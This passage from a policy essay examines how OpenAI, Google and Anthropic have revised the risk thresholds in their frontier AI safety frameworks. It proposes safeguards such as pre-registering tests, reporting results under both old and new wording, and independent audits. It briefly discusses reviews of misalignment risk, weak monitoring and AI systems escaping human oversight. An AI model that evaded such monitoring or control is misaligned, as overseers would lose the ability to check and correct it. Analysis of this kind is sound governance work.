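Removing the lower levels was mostly a simplification, because they had little effect on safeguards. But they could show readers a risk growing before it became serious, as when OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion in 2024. Under the new framework, a model below High gets no rating. The old release rule used a second rating on the same scale, and OpenAI replaced it with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to judgment.

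OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and decided to handle it through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The removal follows from OpenAI's new criterion that a tracked risk must be instantaneous or irremediable, since persuasion usually works slowly. But a lie that decides an election may be very hard to remedy. Five months later, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework, and OpenAI covered manipulation again in the document it wrote in 2026 to comply with the law.

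No published test result suggests that a model was about to reach High for persuasion in April 2025, so it would be unfair to infer that OpenAI changed its framework to allow the release of o3 the next day. It is harder to refute the charge that OpenAI stopped measuring a risk before it became inconvenient, because outsiders no longer get the ratings that would settle the question.

The same revision added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Loosening the requirement in advance has an advantage over waiting until the rival appears, because OpenAI wrote its conditions before it knew which company or model they would apply to, and outsiders can hold it to them. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 is similar, but Anthropic changed its general rule rather than adding an exception, and did so before the situation it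 feared had arisen.

In 2026, while OpenAI was deciding whether Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, it announced that it would rewrite its framework. It still applied the 2025 wording to Astra, and found in September that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. In November it was still using the 2025 levels for its GPT-6.2 models. The safety rules it described that month mostly concern the checks a model must pass between research and release.

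Although the wording hadn't changed, the framework's provision for a halt at Critical had no effect because OpenAI already considered Astra's safeguards sufficient when it announced the finding. A company can therefore weaken a threshold without rewriting it, by choosing when to make the finding.

### Google's missing number

Google's February 2025 framework set an unusually precise threshold for cyberattacks. A model would meet it by reducing the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least tenfold. That spring Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the earlier alert threshold but not this one. Version 3 of the framework, published in September, replaced the number with uplift sufficient to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google rewrote its threshold for weapons in much the same terms.

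Google said the changes sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The new test is closer to what people care about. Suppose a model cuts the cost of a serious attack from $1 million to $200,000. That fivefold reduction would fall short of the old threshold, but the model should meet the new one if the lower cost led to several additional severe attacks a year.

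So the change could cover more models, which makes it hard to call a loosening. But the new threshold is much harder for outsiders to check. Researchers can compare the cost of an attack with and without a model, at least roughly. They can't do the same for expected harm unless Google publishes how many attackers it assumes there are and how much damage each would do. Google removed the figure after a model had come close enough to set off the alert, when a figure would have been most useful.

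Version 3.1, in April 2026, made the framework more cautious by adding the Tracked Capability Levels, though not for cyberattacks.

### Does a threshold that moves still bind?

The companies can fairly defend most of these changes by pointing out how little anyone knew in 2023. If Anthropic had kept its first threshold for autonomous replication, it might have spent months protecting models that didn't need it instead of working on the biological safeguards that Opus 4 did need. Mowshowitz also observes that companies will never write a strict rule if they can never relax it.

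He objects to how easily companies change their thresholds. Originally, a company was supposed to agree in advance to take a particular action if a particular thing happened. He now expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold, but seems harmless, to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He thinks the company should honour the threshold anyway, even at a real sacrifice, because people rushing towards a release are very good at finding reasons why a result shouldn't count. He doesn't think companies are merely cynical, because he also expects them to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss.

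None of the amendments in the table clearly tightens a threshold that a model was approaching. If the early thresholds were honest guesses, one might expect about half of them to have been too lenient, and companies to have tightened thresholds about as often as they loosened them when models came close. When companies did become stricter, they usually added a threshold for a risk that was still some way off, such as automated research in 2024, or improved their reporting and oversight.

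This is suggestive, but companies may have deliberately made their first guesses cautious, in which case most corrections would loosen the rules even without any pressure. Critics are also more likely to notice when a company removes a requirement just before a release than when it adds one. The strongest evidence against a company therefore comes from cases where a model's result would have been different, or at least much harder to defend, under the old wording. The novel-weapons threshold is probably the best example, and the insider exclusion may be another.

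Anthropic could have kept the old novel-weapons threshold for one more model without losing much. It was going to apply the safeguards to Mythos 5 anyway, so it could have judged the model under both the old and new wording and published both results. A company that keeps a promise to pause development, by contrast, may lose researchers, customers and influence over the rest of the industry. Even if those risks justify breaking that promise, they don't justify changing the novel-weapons threshold.

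Companies have recently applied their thresholds more strictly than the wording would suggest. OpenAI rewrote its Critical threshold only after finding that it had been crossed. Three weeks after announcing that it had met the automated-research threshold, Anthropic had still not amended it. Anthropic then went further than its policy required by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

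Defenders of version 3.0 can cite this as evidence that a company can act responsibly without a binding promise, and in April Anthropic had made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But it is also free to decide when to resume, whereas under the old promise outsiders could at least have asked whether the safeguards for the next level were ready.

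## Rules that limit retroactive threshold changes

A company that can rewrite a threshold after seeing a model's results can always avoid crossing it. It could make this harder for itself by fixing its tests in advance, explaining every change publicly, reporting results under both the old and new wording, or letting outsiders review its decisions. Lawmakers have started to require some of these safeguards. Each helps, but a determined company can get around any one of them.

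### Fixing the test in advance

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If the researchers can decide afterwards which of these was the main result, they will often find one that improved. A 1997 law led the US government to set up ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers name their primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked.

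*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements from before and after this change, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, unregistered | Published from 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
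| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success, not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. They found that researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons probably weren't the reason. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. Another possible explanation, which they don't discuss, is a change in the outcomes measured. Roughly half of the earlier trials on their list measured success by something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes,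 which are harder to prevent. Low success rates are also normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

Registration also fails if nobody checks it. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that only 147 of 323 published trials had been properly registered. In 46 of those (31%), the published primary outcomes differed from the registered ones. The effect of the switch could be determined in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. Anyone could have spotted these switches by comparing the article with the registry.

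Researchers who can't change the outcome can still respond to a disappointing result in other ways. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* lists seven common responses, including not publishing the result and searching for a subgroup that benefited. It explains that these researchers are responding rationally to their incentives and aren't necessarily being underhand. An AI company close to a release date has stronger incentives than most researchers do.

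### What a company would have to register

Suppose a company has five tests of the same dangerous ability, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the cut-off on each one by luck. The model has a 20% chance of looking safe if the company names one test in advance, but about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) if the company can choose the test after seeing the results, assuming the results are independent.

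If the company registered only a cut-off score, it could still change almost everything else. A useful entry for a hypothetical biology threshold might look like this.

| What to register | Example |
|---|---|
| Who gets help, and with what | Biology graduates with no laboratory experience, on a harmless stand-in for a weapons task |
| Baseline | The internet, without AI chatbots |
| Test | 200 people in each group, with graders who don't know who used the model |
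| Model | The version planned for release, with a search tool and refusals switched off |
| Cut-off | A gain of 20 percentage points in the success rate |
| Unclear results | The threshold counts as crossed unless the whole 95% confidence interval is below 20 points |
| Consequence | Stronger safeguards before release |
| Faulty test | An outside reviewer must agree that it is faulty, and the company publishes the original result anyway |

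The date of registration matters as much as the content. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied had started before 2000, so many of them probably registered after they had begun. AI companies test interim versions of a model throughout training, so a company that registers its threshold just before the final test may already have a good idea of the result. To rule this out, it would have to register before testing any version.

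A fully public entry could also help attackers, and the test questions might end up in a future model's training data. The company could publish the cut-off and the rule for unclear results, and give a dated copy of the rest to a regulator or outside evaluator.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California, New York and the European Union don't stop a company from changing its thresholds, but they require it to document the change.

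| | California, Senate Bill 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| Change that triggers the duty | A "material modification" | A "material modification" | Any update |
| What the company provides | The new framework and a justification, in public | The same | The full framework, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed, to the EU's AI Office |
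| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither state defines "material modification". A court that borrowed the test from securities law would treat a change as material if a reasonable reader would consider it important when judging how the company manages its risks. Raising a cut-off from 50% to 60% would surely count. A company could more plausibly argue that a change of wording, such as Anthropic's new definition of help with novel weapons, was only a clarification. This argument would not arise under the Code, which covers every update. The Code also requires an early review if a company has reason to think its framework's adequacy has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident.

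California's deadline for publishing the reasons for a change runs from the date of the change, and the law doesn't make the company wait before relying on the new wording. A company could raise a threshold on June 1, release a model the next day and publish its reasons on July 1. By then customers would be using the model, and few people would expect the company to withdraw it if the reasons were weak.

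In Europe, a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas a $1 million penalty in California would be a minor expense for a company that trains frontier models. The European fines are for breaking the AI Act, since the Code is voluntary. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A misleading statement could cost a publicly traded company far more under securities law.

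More seriously, these duties may not cover the thresholds people care about most. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) keep their compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. If the duties apply only to the compliance document, a company could loosen a threshold in its main policy without having to justify the change to the state, as long as it left the compliance document unchanged.

### The companies' own rules on amendments

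All twelve frameworks covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provided for updates in some way. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leaders decide on them. Anthropic requires approval from its board, which is further removed than company leaders are from the people trying to release a model.

Anthropic's rule on timing is also better than California's. The company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog. Some entries are informative, such as the one for July 2026, in which Anthropic describes the exact case that the new wording on automated research excludes and explains why. But for the February 2026 rewrite, the largest change, Anthropic only calls it comprehensive and links to a separate explanation.

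These rules cover changes to the text, but a company can also change how it interprets the text. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the policy doesn't require the company to log them. The same person proposes amendments and approves decisions about development and release. If the officer decided that a phrase such as "significantly help" required more than it used to, the changelog wouldn't show it because the wording would be the same. Publishing a dated list of interpretations would fix much of this problem with little effort.

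Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. Its policy has no similar promise for capability thresholds, where one would be more useful.

Another safeguard is that Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches anonymously and can go to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a summary every quarter. But a retroactive amendment removes the breach, so an employee who thought the old threshold was right would have nothing to report under this process.

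### Reporting both results

When a company changes its accounting method, accounting standards usually require it to recalculate earlier years under the new method, so that investors can distinguish real improvement from the effect of the change. AI companies could similarly judge the next model under both the old and new thresholds.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a gain of 20 percentage points in novices' success rate on a laboratory task, compared with people who have no AI. The company then changes the baseline to people using 2023 AI models, because anyone can now use those models. In its trials, 10% of people succeed without AI and 22% succeed with a 2023 model. The success rates with the company's own models are as follows.

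| Model | Success rate | Gain under the old threshold | Gain under the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 28% | 18 points, not crossed | 6 points, not crossed |
| New model | 35% | 25 points, crossed | 13 points, not crossed |

If the company published only the last column, readers would see a model well below the threshold. With both columns, they can see that the new model is the first for which the change of baseline matters. The company may still be right to change the baseline, but it has to defend the change to readers who can see its effect.

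The company also has to decide which result to act on. The cautious choice is to apply the old threshold's safeguards to any model already in training when the wording changed, which removes most of the benefit of a last-minute amendment. This would be a small burden when the safeguards already exist, but a large one when the old threshold calls for a halt to development.

A company could still loosen its threshold gradually. Suppose it raises the required gain from 20 points to 24 when a model reaches 23, and from 24 to 28 when the next model reaches 27. Each report would compare only the latest two versions, so the second would omit the original 20. The company should keep the first version in the table as long as it can still run the test.

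Some reports already do this in part. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the thresholds that changed since the previous report.

In May, METR had to update its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic planned to change the report. METR published the original and updated reviews together, each with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see the criticism METR had made before Anthropic responded to it.

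### What outside reviewers can check

In METR's October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and had no broader access to the company.

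Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do much harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

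METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, from August 12 to October 29 Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers, though it could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

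The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that six METR staff have had employee-like access to Anthropic's systems since October 15 and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even employee-like access isn't enough, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that accounting rules would probably force some of these reviewers to step aside. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its reviews still have value. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

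A legal duty would at least stop companies from choosing whether to have an audit. Illinois passed the first such state law in July 2026. It will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Company policies could change several times before then, as Anthropic amended its own five times between February and July 2026 alone.

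Congress hasn't passed anything comparable. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the AI policy publication Transformer (2026) described three major proposals, none of which was law as of December 4. All three would create a federal regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. A regulator with these powers could apply its own threshold, which would make a company's late amendment matter much less. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it stronger than one of the congressional bills in some ways and weaker in others, and objects to how much state law it would override.

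### Following the policy and having the right threshold

Suppose a company sets its threshold at 50%, registers the test, scores the model honestly at 45% and releases it. If models become dangerous at 30%, the company has released a dangerous model, but an auditor who checks whether it followed its policy will find nothing wrong. Another company might fail the same audit because it finished a test three days late, even though its threshold is sensible and its model harmless.

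Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its policy about once a year, and states that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can find a missing report or an amendment that the board never approved, but it can't establish that an amendment set the wrong threshold. External reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports do comment on its reasoning and on the level of risk, but the policy doesn't specifically call for them to assess whether a change to a threshold was justified.

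Compliance is much easier to audit than the threshold itself because the auditor can compare what the company did with what it wrote. To check the threshold, an auditor needs some independent idea of where the danger starts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks nobody has that yet for loss of control, where AI systems escape human oversight. She argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that talk of auditing them is premature.

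Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and everyone could judge how good the investigators were. For threshold changes, this would mean publishing the evidence behind an amendment as well as the reason for it. For example, other researchers could examine and repeat a trial in which people with a certain ability still failed at the next step, but they would find it hard to argue with a bare statement that "we now believe this ability is less dangerous."

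Waiting for that science before checking compliance would be a mistake, though. An auditor can usefully confirm that a company registered its threshold in January and changed it in May, even if nobody knows which version was right.

### Whether strict rules would make thresholds vaguer

The main objection to these strict rules is that companies write their own thresholds and can respond by promising less. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that writes "a gain of 20 points" takes a legal risk that it could mostly avoid by writing "significant help". It could also leave the threshold out of the legal document.

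There are signs that this is happening. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for creating a compliance framework that is weaker than its main policy and makes no binding commitments about how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both this framework and the February rewrite of the main policy as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic does need flexibility, but regulators can't enforce much if the legal document commits the company to little.

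Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring thresholds to meet a minimum level of precision. The EU Code already requires risk tiers to be measurable, while California only requires a company to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. A regulator could also require every threshold to come with a test, a baseline and a rule for unclear results, but let the company choose the numbers. Even if the company chose lenient numbers, outsiders could compare them with its competitors' numbers, which they can't do when thresholds rely on words like "significantly".

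The rules could also treat tightening a threshold differently from loosening one. A company should be able to tighten a threshold immediately, since delay would only leave people less protected. A looser threshold could apply only to models whose training starts after the company publishes it, unless an outside reviewer agrees that the old one was plainly wrong. Companies could then still fix their mistakes, and would have less reason to write vague thresholds for fear of being stuck with a bad one. But they could not, on their own, loosen a threshold for a model they had already tested.
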